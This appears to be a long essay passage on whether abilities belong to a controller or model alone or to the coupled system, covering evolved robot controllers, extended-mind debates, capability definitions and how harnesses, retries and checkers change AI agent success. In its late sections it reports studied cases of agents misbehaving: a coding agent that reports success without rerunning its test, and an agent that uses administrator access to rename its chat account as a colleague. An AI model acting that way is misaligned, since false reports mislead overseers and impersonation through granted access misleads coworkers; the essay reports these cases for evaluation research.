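Without input, φ settles at 0.11, and small disturbances there die away at a rate of 8.87 without oscillating. The coupled robot's behavior varies with s. At s = 1.5 it moves in corkscrew-like loops, at 2.5 it takes a fairly direct path, and at 8 it approaches in a slow spiral. The loops change abruptly to steadier paths at about s = 2.4.

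Aguilera and colleagues stress that no study of the isolated controller could have revealed this change. That is true, but it follows from the fact that s multiplies the input, so s has no effect on a controller that receives none. They found the change by solving the equations for the controller, body and stimulus together, so someone who knew all the parts could have predicted it.

The replay copy was surprisingly faithful. Near the resting point, the gap between the copy's phase φ* and the original's is

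φ*(t) − φ(t) = [φ*(0) − φ(0)]e^(−8.87t)

which halves about every 0.08 seconds. Without noise, the copy soon matches the original. When the researchers added separate random noise to each, the gap never closed, and its variance was about six times that of the difference between the two noise signals. Some of this increase would occur in any system that carries part of each disturbance over to the next moment, so the figure does not show that the coupled robot was six times steadier.

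The copy did worse when the researchers kept restarting the robot from random states, so the input rarely fitted the copy's state. They plotted the rate of change of φ against φ. The copy's plot was a blurred version of the isolated controller's, while the coupled robot's had a different shape.

### Chaos in a single neuron

Froese and colleagues tested whether coupling could make a small controller chaotic by evolving pairs of simulated robots to find each other by sound in an empty arena and stay close. Each robot began with three neurons, and the researchers reduced this to one, which was still enough for the task. The robots spiralled towards each other, collided and bounced, and their neurons' activity rose and fell in a pattern that never quite repeated.

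To test for chaos, the researchers estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a tiny difference between two states grows. In a system whose state stays bounded, a positive exponent indicates chaos. The estimate was 0.091 for the neuron in a coupled robot and −0.414 for the same neuron in isolation, where its activity quickly settled at a fixed value.

Chaos is surprising here because the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem rules it out in smooth two-variable systems that follow a fixed rule. Each state in such a system has only one direction of change, so trajectories cannot cross. They lie on a flat surface, and one that stays within a bounded region cannot wander forever without crossing its own path. It has to approach a resting point, a closed loop or, less often, a set of resting points joined by other trajectories. A third variable makes chaos possible by letting a trajectory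 pass above or below its earlier path. A single neuron has only one variable, so it cannot even oscillate in isolation.

But the theorem does not show that the neuron needs a loop, since suitable input is enough for two neurons. When Beer drove the two-neuron network with a regular wave, its exponent was 0.023. This is consistent with the theorem because the wave's position in its cycle acts as a third variable.

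A regular wave would not be enough for a single neuron, since the neuron and the wave together have only two variables. An irregular recording might be. Froese and colleagues did not try a replay, but we can work out from their equation what one would do. Suppose two copies of the neuron receive the same recording, and let δ be a small difference between their states. Then

τδ′ = (−1 + wσ′)δ

where τ is the neuron's time constant, w is the strength of its connection to itself and σ′ is the slope of its response curve, which never exceeds ¼. If w is less than 4, the difference always shrinks, and a copy that receives the recording will come to reproduce the original's chaotic activity. Evolution could choose values of w up to 8, so this might not hold for every robot. Where it does hold, the neuron needs only a chaotic input to behave chaotically. The coupled pair was still necessary to create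 that input, because neither robot produced one alone and the arena was otherwise empty.

The robots' bodies were also essential. When the researchers let the robots pass through each other, the pair came to rest at the same spot and the neurons' activity settled. In the original simulation, robots instantly swap velocities when they collide, so the coupled system is not smooth. Hard collisions between round objects can produce chaos without any controller. The exponent also comes from a single pair of robots, and the researchers say they do not know how representative it is.

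### Partners that do not respond

Candadai, Setzler and colleagues later addressed the small sample in *Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics* (2019) by running the evolutionary process 100 times, using two-neuron robots that could also vary the loudness of their sound. They selected for neural entropy, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when the neurons' activity spreads evenly over its possible values. Robots that evolved in pairs reached higher entropy than robots that evolved alone.

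The researchers then replaced one robot in each pair with a "ghost" that repeated its movements from an earlier trial. In most cases, the live partner's entropy fell. In one pair, the robots had entropies of 0.757 and 0.876 together, and the live robot's fell to 0.471 with a ghost. Unlike in a strict replay, the live robot could still change what it heard by moving around the ghost, and it lost only its partner's responses.

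The drop might have occurred only because the robots had evolved with responsive partners and were now in unfamiliar conditions. Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues tested this by evolving robots with a ghost from the start, this time with three neurons each. These robots reached higher neural entropy than robots that evolved with live partners, so a rich enough recording could replace the partner by that measure. Their movements were still less complex, measured by how irregularly their direction changed. The entropy comparison probably favours the ghost, because the researchers took the recording from the best run with live partners but compared the results with the average of all 100 live runs.

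A third neuron did not make up for isolation. Three-neuron robots that evolved alone still had low neural entropy and moved in regular patterns. *Shrunken Social Brains?* (2021) reports a similar result with a different measure, the number of variables needed to account for a neuron's activity. This number was higher on average in two-neuron robots with a partner than in isolated three-neuron robots.

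### Circles and diamonds

Beer's best-known model agent performs a task closer to what people ordinarily call thinking. It moves left and right along the bottom of a simulated space while an object falls from above, and it evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, quotes Beer's conclusion that the agent's network "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds". On Beer's account, the distinction arises only as the network, body and environment interact. De Pinedo and Noble, in *Mind/body problems?*, agree that Beer's analysis reveals no circle or diamond detectors inside the agent. They add that nobody could make sense of its equations without also knowing that the agent catches circles.

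In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, Paul Fitzpatrick evolved new agents with the same kind of body and network and examined their internal workings. He found that they responded to width rather than shape. The circles were normally 30 units wide and the diamonds 42.4. An agent avoided a circle as wide as a normal diamond and caught a diamond as narrow as a normal circle.

The agent first moved towards any object, and then two of its seven sensors determined whether it approached or fled. The two sensors detected a circle at separate times, with a gap between them, whereas their detections of a diamond overlapped. Fitzpatrick could make the agent approach or flee by artificially changing the length of the gap. Briefly disturbing either of two particular neurons had the same effect, but only during a short period before the agent committed itself. The agent's initial movement helps to produce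 the timing cue, so someone studying the network in isolation would not know which signals to supply. Yet the decision depended on identifiable neurons at an identifiable time, which one might not expect from Beer's conclusion.

Clark doubts that this kind of explanation applies to people, who can know that they are making a mistake while they make it. The model agent has no judgement separate from its movements, so its behaviour is the only evidence of what it can tell apart.

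### Rhythms without a body

Experiments on animals show that a nervous system can produce the rhythms of movement without sensory feedback from the body. In 1911, the physiologist Thomas Graham Brown reported on cats whose spinal cords he had separated from their brains and whose hind legs could no longer send sensory signals to the cord. The muscles that bend and straighten the leg still contracted in turn, as they do in walking. Later researchers removed the spinal cord of the lamprey, an eel-like fish, and bathed it in a chemical that excites neurons. The isolated cord produced waves of activity that travelled from head to tail, as in swimming. Biologists use the term "central pattern generator" for a circuit that can create a rhythm without rhythmic input.

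These circuits do not exactly reproduce the movement of an intact animal. In 1961, the zoologist Donald Wilson cut off the sensory signals from locusts' wings, and the flight muscles kept their basic pattern but at only about half the normal frequency. An isolated nerve cord also cannot adjust a step to a slope or a stumble, because it receives no information about either. Outside input can restore some of this control. If an experimenter bends one end of an isolated lamprey cord back and forth, the cord's rhythm can synchronize with the bending.

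Chiel and colleagues report that the clusters of neurons that control feeding in the sea slug *Aplysia* still produce their patterns of activity after removal from the body, but each pattern lasts longer and is more intense. In the intact animal, signals from the muscles and the food trigger the change from one phase of feeding to the next, whereas in isolation slower processes among the neurons eventually bring it about.

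A circuit with its own rhythm can also reveal a good deal about how the whole animal behaves. Proekt and colleagues used the dynamics of the slug's feeding circuit to predict the environment the slug is adapted to. They simulated slugs with these dynamics under different supplies of seaweed and found that the slugs fed best in a narrow range of conditions, similar to those in the wild. Observations of real slugs feeding confirmed the main predictions.

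Learning may depend on the loop more than rhythm does. In a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, one kitten walked around while a harness carried a second kitten along a matching path, so the two saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked developed normal visually guided movement. Aguilera, Bedia and Barandiaran compare the carried kitten to their replay copy, whose connections did not store information about the choice of light. Both systems could change with experience, but receiving the right kind of input was not enough for them to learn normally.

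### Loop, input or neither

The basic rhythms of stepping, swimming and flight need neither a loop nor a patterned input, although isolated circuits often need steady stimulation to start. A suitable input is enough to produce chaos in a two-neuron network and high neural entropy in a robot that evolved with a recording. The light-seeking robot's stored preference needed the loop, at least in the one robot that the researchers studied. The HKB robot's path to the source also needed the loop, because a robot cannot correct its course if its movements do not change what it senses.

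Froese and colleagues' neuron is an example of how a behaviour that needs only suitable input can still be hard to find by testing a part in isolation. Playing the right recording to the isolated neuron would probably make it chaotic, but a tester would first have to obtain that recording. A tester who knew nothing about the robots' bodies would have had little reason to try that input among all the others.

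## Whether an ability belongs to the model or to the whole system

One could say that the neuron studied by Froese and colleagues was capable of chaos all along and lacked only the right input, or that the capacity belonged to the pair of robots that created the input. Both descriptions fit the same equations. Philosophers of mind have argued over a similar choice about people and their tools since the 1990s, and evaluators face it whenever they report that a model "can" do something.

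### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the video game Tetris, where a player has to decide whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Rotating the shape mentally takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button, and players do this partly to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers argue that something outside the head is part of the thinking if it does a job that we would call thinking inside the head. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

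Their best-known example concerns two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. They also imagine a twin of Otto, whose body and brain are identical to his but whose notebook gives 51st Street by mistake, so he walks to the wrong street. An examiner who took away both notebooks and questioned Otto and his twin would find no difference between them.

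Clark and Chalmers don't count every notebook as part of its owner's mind. Otto's qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it, can easily get at the information in it and trusts it automatically. They are less sure whether he must also have consciously accepted the information in the past. They also consider the objection that real thinking must be portable, so that only what a person brings to every task should count. They grant that this portable core is "of interest in its own right", but reply that what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when needed, as a notebook can be.

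The weak step in parity arguments is the comparison between processes inside the head and those outside it. Kirchhoff argues in *Extended cognition and constitution* that these arguments either count too much as part of the mind or reach no conclusion because nobody can determine how finely to describe the two processes. Otto's notebook and Inga's memory match if the job is "storing an address", but not if the description includes how human memories form and fade.

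### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke that the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to treat something as part of a system because it is coupled to that system. The nerves that drive a muscle, for example, are coupled to the muscle but are not part of it.

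They think a "mark of the cognitive" is missing, meaning an account of what makes a process a case of thinking. They propose that thinking must involve meanings that, unlike a stop sign's, do not come from social convention. They admit that cognitive psychology has no established theory on this point. Their position is less absolute than the joke suggests. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, notes that they accept extended thinking as logically possible and deny only that it occurs.

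Adams and Aizawa's logical point is correct, but it doesn't refute the notebook argument. Clark replies that a single neuron in the visual cortex doesn't think either, yet it is part of a brain that does. On his view, a pencil coupled in the right way would be part of a larger system that thinks, even though the pencil itself doesn't. This answers the joke about the pencil, but Adams and Aizawa do not accept that trust and easy access are enough to make a coupling the right kind.

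Researchers who use dynamical systems theory use mutual dependence to decide whether something belongs to a system. Otto's notebook passes this test because he writes in it and later acts on what he wrote. A printed guidebook fails, however heavily he relies on it, because reading it does not change it. But nerves and muscle also pass, since signals from the muscle travel back to the nervous system, as do two drivers who react to each other on a motorway. Mutual dependence shows that the nerves and muscle belong to one larger system, but it does not make the nerves part of the muscle, or one driver part of the other's mind.

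Froese and colleagues go further and argue from the properties that a coupled pair has and its members cannot have in isolation. A post on the blog *The Bounds of Cognition* replied to their abstract that wholes commonly have properties their parts lack, so nobody needs heavy mathematics to show it. This is fair, but the mathematics is useful for identifying which variables a researcher has to solve for together.

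Mutual dependence is also too narrow a criterion for deciding what an AI test should include. If a coding agent reads a manual but never edits it, the manual would count as external to the system, even though the agent might fail every task without it.

### What "can" means for a model

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, ask what makes a capability claim true and leave aside the boundaries of the mind. They count only the function that scores possible next tokens as the model. They treat the prompt, the sampling rule, any content filters and any software that runs the model's code as background conditions.

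Harding and Sharadin reject defining a model's ability as reliable success under some set of background conditions, because a model can succeed by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer "57" to whatever question comes next, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly without adding the numbers.

They therefore borrow an idea that philosophers have applied to people for more than a century, that someone can do a thing if they would succeed on trying. For a model M and a task X, the definition becomes:

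A model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X, across questions, whenever its output is best explained as directed at doing X.

The middle clause stands in for "trying" without requiring the model to have intentions. Harding and Sharadin suggest a two-part test. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when they change something that doesn't. If a model is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model that follows an instruction to say 57 fails the first part. A model that follows an instruction to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even if it happens to pick 57.

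The evaluator discards the outputs in which the model did not try the task and measures success on the rest. Refusing a dangerous request therefore does not show that a model lacks the ability. Harding and Sharadin argue that the usual training from human feedback makes models less likely to try harmful tasks but mostly does not change how often they succeed when they try. Similarly, if a content filter blocked every harmful output, the filtered system would lack the ability, but the model inside it would still have it.

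The test for trying can miss real attempts. Suppose a model attempts a hard sum and gives a slightly different wrong answer each time the wording changes. It fails the second part of the test, so the evaluator would discard its errors as non-attempts and overestimate the model's ability. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. They also allow other evidence of trying, including evidence from inside the model.

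### One multiplication, three ways

Suppose an evaluator asks a model for 48,271 × 6,935 and accepts only a final answer. The model gives 334,712,385, which is too low by 47,000, and it gets nearly every problem of this size wrong. The evaluator then adds a code interpreter, a tool that runs short programs. The model writes a one-line program, the harness runs it and puts the correct answer, 334,759,385, into the context, and the model repeats it.

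Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model can do long multiplication, because software that runs its code is an allowed background condition and the model only has to succeed reliably under one set of conditions. The model also passes the test for trying, since its answer rises by 6,935 when the evaluator raises the first number by one and stays the same when the evaluator asks for "the product" instead. Clark and Chalmers' argument suggests the same conclusion, at least for an interpreter that is always attached. The philosopher Brie Gertler summarises their argument as saying that a calculator someone always carries and consistently uses may be part of that person's cognitive processing. Adams and Aizawa could answer that the interpreter did the multiplying and the model merely used it.

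This approach risks allowing too much, as the parity principle did. Suppose the harness detects the multiplication sign, does the calculation and places the answer in the prompt. Almost any model could then "multiply". Harding and Sharadin want to exclude conditions under which a model only repeats what is in the prompt. Secretly altering the number that the tool returns would reveal such copying, but a model with an interpreter would probably repeat the altered number too, because its last step is also copying. The two cases differ at an earlier step, in whether the model wrote the program. It is more accurate to say that the model can write a program for long multiplication, and that the configured system can find the product.

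This description also makes the system's success predictable. The evaluator can check the model's programs without running them. If 99% are correct, and the model copies results correctly 99% of the time, the system should succeed on about 98% of problems. The evaluator can therefore learn that the system does something the unaided model cannot, without running the model and interpreter together. This prediction is easy because the task takes only one tool call and how an interpreter handles multiplication is well known.

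A third version of the test has no interpreter but lets the model write out its working. The model multiplies 48,271 by 5, 30, 900 and 6,000, which gives 241,355, 1,448,130, 43,443,900 and 289,626,000, and adds the results to get 334,759,385. The harness only keeps the model's own text in the context, as paper would for a person. The model does all the arithmetic, so it already had an ability that the answer-only test failed to detect.

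### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists describe such cases using the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because the question is confusingly worded. Similarly, a language model not trained to follow instructions may assign the highest probability to the right answer but be unable to answer in the required format.

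An aid can reveal competence the model already has or supply something it lacks. Working space supplies storage, and an interpreter supplies arithmetic. The "reversal curse" is a less obvious case. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models can often name a celebrity's parent but cannot name the celebrity when given the parent. The same models reverse the relation easily when the relevant facts are in the context. They can reason about the relation, but training stored it in a form that they can retrieve in only one direction. An evaluator who tested them without a search tool might wrongly conclude that they could not reason about it.

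Competence also affects how to compare two models. Harding and Sharadin argue that giving both the same prompt and tools can hold one back more than the other. They would compare the models, each under the conditions that suit it best, as long as each is really attempting the task. The comparison then depends on elicitation, since the evaluator has to find those conditions for each model.

### What recent authors count as the system

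Van Duijn and colleagues warn that studies of AI cognition often differ in what they examine, with one studying a model alone and another studying a model with a harness. A capacity that the model lacks alone can appear when it has a harness. They describe a model trained on taxi rides in Manhattan that predicted the next turn almost perfectly. Its performance collapsed when researchers introduced unusual detours, and the street map they reconstructed from its predictions contained many impossible streets. An agent could keep a real map in a file instead of relying on such a reconstruction. Van Duijn and colleagues would then treat the map as a property of the system rather than the model, with the advantage that people could open and check it.

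They also find far less evidence about agents than about bare models. Researchers have looked inside bare models to see what information the models encode and whether they use it, but have hardly begun to do the same for agents during interaction. When a harness improves an agent's behaviour, researchers may not know whether it has also changed how the model represents the task.

In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose a way to measure what agents do over a whole run without deciding what thinking is. They would score each run on five properties: sensitivity to context, consistency over time, coordination between tools or senses, adaptation to feedback, and monitoring of the agent's own progress. To test adaptation, for example, an evaluator inserts different kinds of error into the tool outputs and checks whether the agent changes its plan.

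Upreti and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coding agent that fixes a faulty comparison sign, overwrites its own fix while dealing with a second error, and then reports success without rerunning the test. Each step might look reasonable on its own, and a pass-or-fail score would record only the failure. The five proposed scores are meant to locate the problem in the agent's memory, planning and control of the run. Upreti and colleagues predict that agents with equal success rates will have different profiles and fail in different ways once deployed, but they leave the experiment to future work.

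Enactivists hold that thinking consists of active engagement with the world. Upreti and colleagues say that an enactivist could treat the scores as a measure of coupling, and that an evaluator who rejects enactivism could use the same scores. But their approach is not fully neutral, because measuring the trajectory already favours the configured system as the unit of testing, whatever one believes about minds.

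Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues from an enactivist view for a much larger unit of evaluation. Johnson holds that static benchmarks cannot adequately evaluate generative AI because models, people and institutions continually shape one another's values. That may be right for a study of how chatbots influence public opinion, but it would be unworkable as a general rule, since almost everything is connected to something else and every test needs a boundary. An evaluator testing whether an agent can break into a network needs to include the network and its defenders but can usually leave out public opinion.

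The unit being evaluated may not need a body. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. Grounding means that symbols get consistent meanings from something outside themselves, and embodiment means being present in physical space. They argue that prediction requires neither. In their view, the other three properties require grounding, and learning about causes also requires acting and seeing the results, but a digital environment can provide all of this. They imagine an agent that sets out to earn money on the internet by selling software and data services, helped by a person who only follows its instructions.

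Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that the conclusion depends heavily on the definitions. Someone who thinks that intelligence includes a feel for physical objects will not accept it. But removing the body leaves the loop intact, and Beer's equations don't depend on either half of the loop being biological.

Ma and Narayanan go further and claim that a program that only manipulates symbols, without interaction, could not generalise beyond its training. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment that makes this doubtful. Researchers trained a small model only to predict legal moves in recorded sequences from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. The model formed an internal record of the board, and when the researchers edited that record, it predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. A model can therefore learn some of the structure of a world from recordings,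 and a test of the model alone can detect what it has learned.

### Testing the system without locating the mind

Suppose a bank wants an agent to calculate payments using a code interpreter and needs to know how often the totals will be wrong. Clark might count the interpreter as part of the agent's mind, and Adams and Aizawa would not. Both sides can still expect the totals to be wrong without the interpreter and correct with it. Whether customers lose money depends on what the configured system does, so the bank can insist on testing the agent with its tools whichever side is right.

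Resolving the philosophical dispute would also not settle whether evaluators must test a model together with its tools and environment. The evaluator in the multiplication example could predict the system's success from separate tests even if Clark and Chalmers are right, and a loop of many steps may still be too complicated to predict that way if Adams and Aizawa are right.

It can still matter which part an ability belongs to when someone has to decide what to change. A bank can fix bad arithmetic by adding an interpreter. A developer worried about a harmful ability can change the model's weights or its own harness, but it cannot withdraw a tool that anyone can download. (Whether safety itself can be a property of a model is a separate dispute.)

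Harding and Sharadin's definition is most useful here if the evaluator states which background conditions are fixed and which can vary. Users of a commercial chatbot can typically change only the prompt. If the chatbot has no code interpreter and does badly at long multiplication under every prompt the evaluator tries, the evaluator can reasonably report that result for the chatbot. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can add an interpreter, so the same result is weak evidence of what people will be able to do with the model.

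## What changes when a fixed model runs in a loop

Giving a model a code interpreter, room to write out its working, or a second attempt can turn a wrong answer into a right one without changing the model's weights. The weights determine how the model responds to a given context, but in a loop each new context depends on what the model has already written and what its tools or environment returned.

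### The probability of a run

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, express this as a formula. Let hₜ be the history at step t, meaning everything the agent has read and written so far. The model chooses action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | hₜ), and the environment returns observation oₜ₊₁ with a probability that we can write as q(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ). Adding the action and the observation to the old history gives the new one. The probability of a whole trajectory τ is then the product over all its steps:

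P(τ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · q(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

If the harness shortens or rearranges the history, the model receives C(hₜ) instead of hₜ. The function π is the same at every step and in every environment.

In the login example, suppose the model fixes the bug on its first attempt 60% of the time. When that attempt fails and the model can see the failed edit and the resulting error message, it fixes the bug 80% of the time. A test that grades a single answer gives a score of 60%, while a loop that allows one retry gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 92%. The model is the same in both cases, but the single-answer test doesn't measure its 80% success rate on retries because it never shows the model a failed edit.

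An evaluator who knew both figures could calculate the 92% without running the loop. Similarly, someone who knew π for every possible history and also knew q could in principle calculate the probability of any trajectory.

In practice, there are far too many histories. If an agent can choose among ten commands at each step, and each command has two possible results, ten steps allow about ten trillion histories. Real agents write their commands as free text, so they have far more options. The evaluator also needs q, and nobody has a complete description of how a live website or a human user will respond.

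A test set could leave out most of these histories, because many rarely occur and the model probably treats similar ones alike. But the evaluator must know which are common, and that depends on all the earlier values of π and q. The simplest way to find out is to run the loop. With a hundred independent runs, the standard error for a success rate of 50% is five percentage points, however many histories are possible.

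### Reading its own earlier output

After the first step, the model's input includes its own earlier output. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this with a deliberately easy task. Each model was given a list of words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

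The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. At turn 100, accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, which the researchers attribute to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. Larger models were no less susceptible to these errors, but models trained to reason before answering were not affected by them.

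A test without history would have missed this weakness. But Sinha and colleagues confirmed it by writing the histories themselves, so an evaluator who already suspects a particular weakness may not need a live loop to test for it.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, edited completed conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task piece by piece. They kept the user's messages, replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

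They also selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the score. This figure probably overstates the effect of the history, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and a new answer can be better by chance. For one of the five models, they also replayed conversations without edits, and the edits improved scores more than replaying alone did. A model's earlier words can therefore change the outcome of a particular conversation even though removing them makes little difference on average.

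### Compounding and correcting errors

Suppose an agent has to complete 100 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and a single error ruins the run, the agent succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

In the second case, the harness has a checker that catches 90% of errors, never rejects a correct step and allows one retry, which also has a 99% chance of being right. The success rate per step becomes 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.99891, and the success rate over 100 steps rises to about 90%. The model's weights are the same in both cases. The table shows how the result depends on the checker and the retry.

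| Harness | Success per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 99% | 37% |
| Catches 90% of errors, retry right 99% of the time | 99.89% | 90% |
| Same, but also rejects 5% of correct steps | 99.84% | 85% |
| Catches 50% of errors, retry right 99% of the time | 99.50% | 60% |
| Catches 90% of errors, retry right 50% of the time | 99.45% | 58% |

The last two rows are realistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that checkers often rely on the same information as the agent, so a misleading web page can fool both. A model that retries from nearly the same context may also repeat its mistake. *Claim Laundering* (2026), a study of agents that trust inaccurate records of their own actions, notes that a checker's veto helps only if the agent then does something better. Evaluators therefore cannot predict how many more tasks the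 agent will finish from a checker's accuracy on recorded steps.

Voting can reduce errors much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes just over a million moves. Models working alone at the time could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost never with many more. The researchers gave each move to a separate model call that received only the information needed for that move. They repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of choosing the right move is

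pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about one error per million moves and a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The system completed the puzzle without an error, using relatively small models. The researchers divided the puzzle into steps themselves, and they acknowledge that a short program could also solve it. The formula holds only if votes are independent. If the model makes the same mistake every time, voting will select that mistake.

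### When steps are not independent

The 37% figure assumes that every run has the same chance of error at each step. Suppose instead that the agent makes no errors on half of the tasks and has 98% accuracy per step on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it now completes about 57% of the 100-step tasks, because the errors are concentrated in the harder half.

This problem has complicated a debate about how agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. An agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and would reach 80% success on tasks about a third as long. Ord later concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

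Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the success curves used in this debate cannot establish that the risk of failure falls during a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce a curve that suggests a falling risk. The curve drops quickly at first, as the hard tasks fail, and then more slowly, because most of the tasks still succeeding are easy. The same curve can even fit a risk that rises within each task.

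Zhao also tested whether the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. In four experiments with two openly available models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to cause the largest part of the drop. A forecast for a long task that multiplies out accuracy on a short one can therefore be too high.

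Errors can also change the odds that later steps succeed. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematical model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an undetected error, or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of all runs get through 100 steps without failing. If contaminated runs have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do. Recovery makes such a large difference because contamination is common but takes time to cause a failure.

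They also used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The first error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, and in most of these no agent acted on it. Feedback in the context is therefore not enough to ensure a correction. The sample can't be used to estimate how often agents correct themselves, because it leaves out runs in which they noticed an error and recovered.

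*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent compounding of errors across steps as a useful baseline, but one that real runs often depart from. It describes a simulated vending-machine business that most capable models usually ran at a profit, though every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a destructive loop and rarely escaped. Average accuracy per step would not reveal this difference between runs.

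### Memory and access

A harness can keep information that would not fit in the model's context or would be lost when a session ends. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* that a model with frozen weights can still adapt through the instructions, examples and documents it receives. Memory makes some of that adaptation last. Zhu and Cai describe Reflexion, a method in which a model writes comments on its failures and reads them before later attempts, which can improve its performance without further training.

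Stored text can also preserve mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues give the example of a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified". The model may then respond reasonably to a false record, and the error can remain long after the original conversation has left the context.

A model that can take actions can create situations that a question-and-answer test would be unlikely to include. In one run that Wang, Wen and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent had administrator access to the company chat and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Renaming the account changed the environment, so restoring the agent's earlier context would not have undone it.

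### Whether a model can absorb its harness

A harness can also add computation by calling the model many times and combining the answers. If further training could put this ability into the weights, testing the retrained model alone could detect it. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) investigated when such training works. They ran a small model in a harness, recorded the runs and trained another model, the student, to reproduce them without the harness. In the main experiments, both models had about 680,000 parameters.

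One task was to write strings from a Dyck language, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket in the right order. Each string had 64 brackets of four kinds. The other task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target. The puzzles used a five-by-five grid with up to three walls. The researchers also tested each model on less familiar examples, which were Dyck strings with the frequencies of the four kinds of bracket reversed and Sokoban puzzles that tended to need longer solutions.

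For both tasks, the harness estimated the model's chance of finishing correctly after each proposed step and tended to undo steps that lowered it. For Sokoban, the harness also used A* search, which keeps a list of possible positions and continues from the one with the lowest total of moves made so far plus the box's distance from the target. The model only had to suggest the two most promising moves from each position. With this harness, the model solved 99% of the familiar puzzles and 98% of the less familiar ones.

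Students of the same size did not match either harness. Those that started from the original model stayed close to its accuracy, and those trained from scratch fell below it. Using 20 times as many recorded runs made little difference. Larger students did better and eventually surpassed the backtracking harness on both tasks. None matched A* search, although the gap shrank from 65 percentage points to 13.

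The researchers report that a student of the same size can absorb a simpler harness, which deleted the last four brackets whenever a checker found a mistake. Their results only partly support this. On familiar strings, the original model alone already reached 94.7%, compared with 97% for the student and 99.6% for the harness with a perfect checker. On less familiar strings, the original model reached 65%, the best student 68% and the harness 87%.

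Longer written reasoning closed the gap between the model alone and the harness on an arithmetic task with 20 operations. Models that had learned to write out 19 or 20 of the steps matched the harness, while those that had learned 18 or fewer did not. The harness included a checker with access to the correct next step, so some of the harness's advantage came from information the model did not have.

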